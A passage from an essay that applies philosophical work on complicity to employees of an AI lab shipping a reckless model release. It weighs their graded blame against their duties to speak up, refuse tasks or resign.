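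Reviewers of *On Complicity and Compromise* have mostly found its framework useful for thinking a case through. Hugo Slim called it "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people to understand their options. Calain (2016), in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, praised the book's precision and noted that humanitarian workers often face ethical problems that leave them with a distressing sense of complicity. That sense is a poor guide to a grade, because a conscientious cluster engineer may feel worse about a release than the growth lead who did much more to bring it about.

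It is safest to give the scores as ranges and explain each number. Two people who disagree about the lobbyist can then see whether they disagree about what she did, knew or wanted. A difference of 0.04, such as the one between the pretraining lead and the head of evaluations, should count as a tie.

### What each person should do

Blame and duty are separate questions. A reviewer of Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that people deciding whether to help a wrongdoer want to know if helping would be justified, and an excuse doesn't answer that. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her job may have a good excuse for staying on a reckless project, but she still has to decide whether she ought to.

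A person with a high grade for complicity can still be doing the right thing. Lepora and Millum argue in *The Tortured Patient* that a doctor should sometimes treat a torture victim, even though this makes the doctor complicit in the torture, because refusing may mean abandoning someone who needs care. A head of evaluations who stays to make a dangerous release less harmful could have a similar justification.

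Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts the general argument but doubts that it applies to the psychological torture developed by the CIA. He argues that the interrogators control the prisoner's situation so completely that a doctor can only do what they require. They also aim to break down the prisoner's mind, so the doctor can't rely on what the prisoner says he wants. In their reply, also called *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin describe their critics' cautions as "well taken". But they argue that a doctor who turns the prisoner away for that reason leaves him with no support, and may reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child.

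Lab staff have far more freedom than Shue's doctor, but his objection suggests a useful test for anyone who says she stays to reduce harm. She should be able to name a change she brought about that her employer had not already decided on. An evaluator who got a launch delayed can pass this test, but an account manager who reads from a script probably can't.

A low grade doesn't excuse anyone from acting. Suppose the on-call engineer, who scores only 0.16, discovers that executives removed a bad test result from the report to the board. If the release would lead to 1,000 break-ins and telling the board has a 5% chance of stopping it, her warning would prevent 50 break-ins on average. Her duty to speak depends on what she can prevent and what she would lose by speaking, and neither has much to do with her small part in training the model.

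Refusing a task is often less of a sacrifice than resigning and can do more good. The account manager could decline to sell the model to customers who won't agree to security checks, and the analyst could refuse to supply a figure he knows is misleading. The growth lead can move the launch date, so she may do more for the public by using that authority than by resigning.

Changing jobs makes more sense when the same wrong is likely to recur. Leaving doesn't reduce a person's blame for a past release, but it keeps her from contributing to the next one. Small contributions also add up over a career, and Katz cites the philosopher Julia Driver's concern that people who get used to making them may become indifferent to wrongdoing in general. An engineer who has worked on five reckless releases, each time telling herself that her part was minor, has a stronger reason to leave than her score for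 any one of them would indicate.
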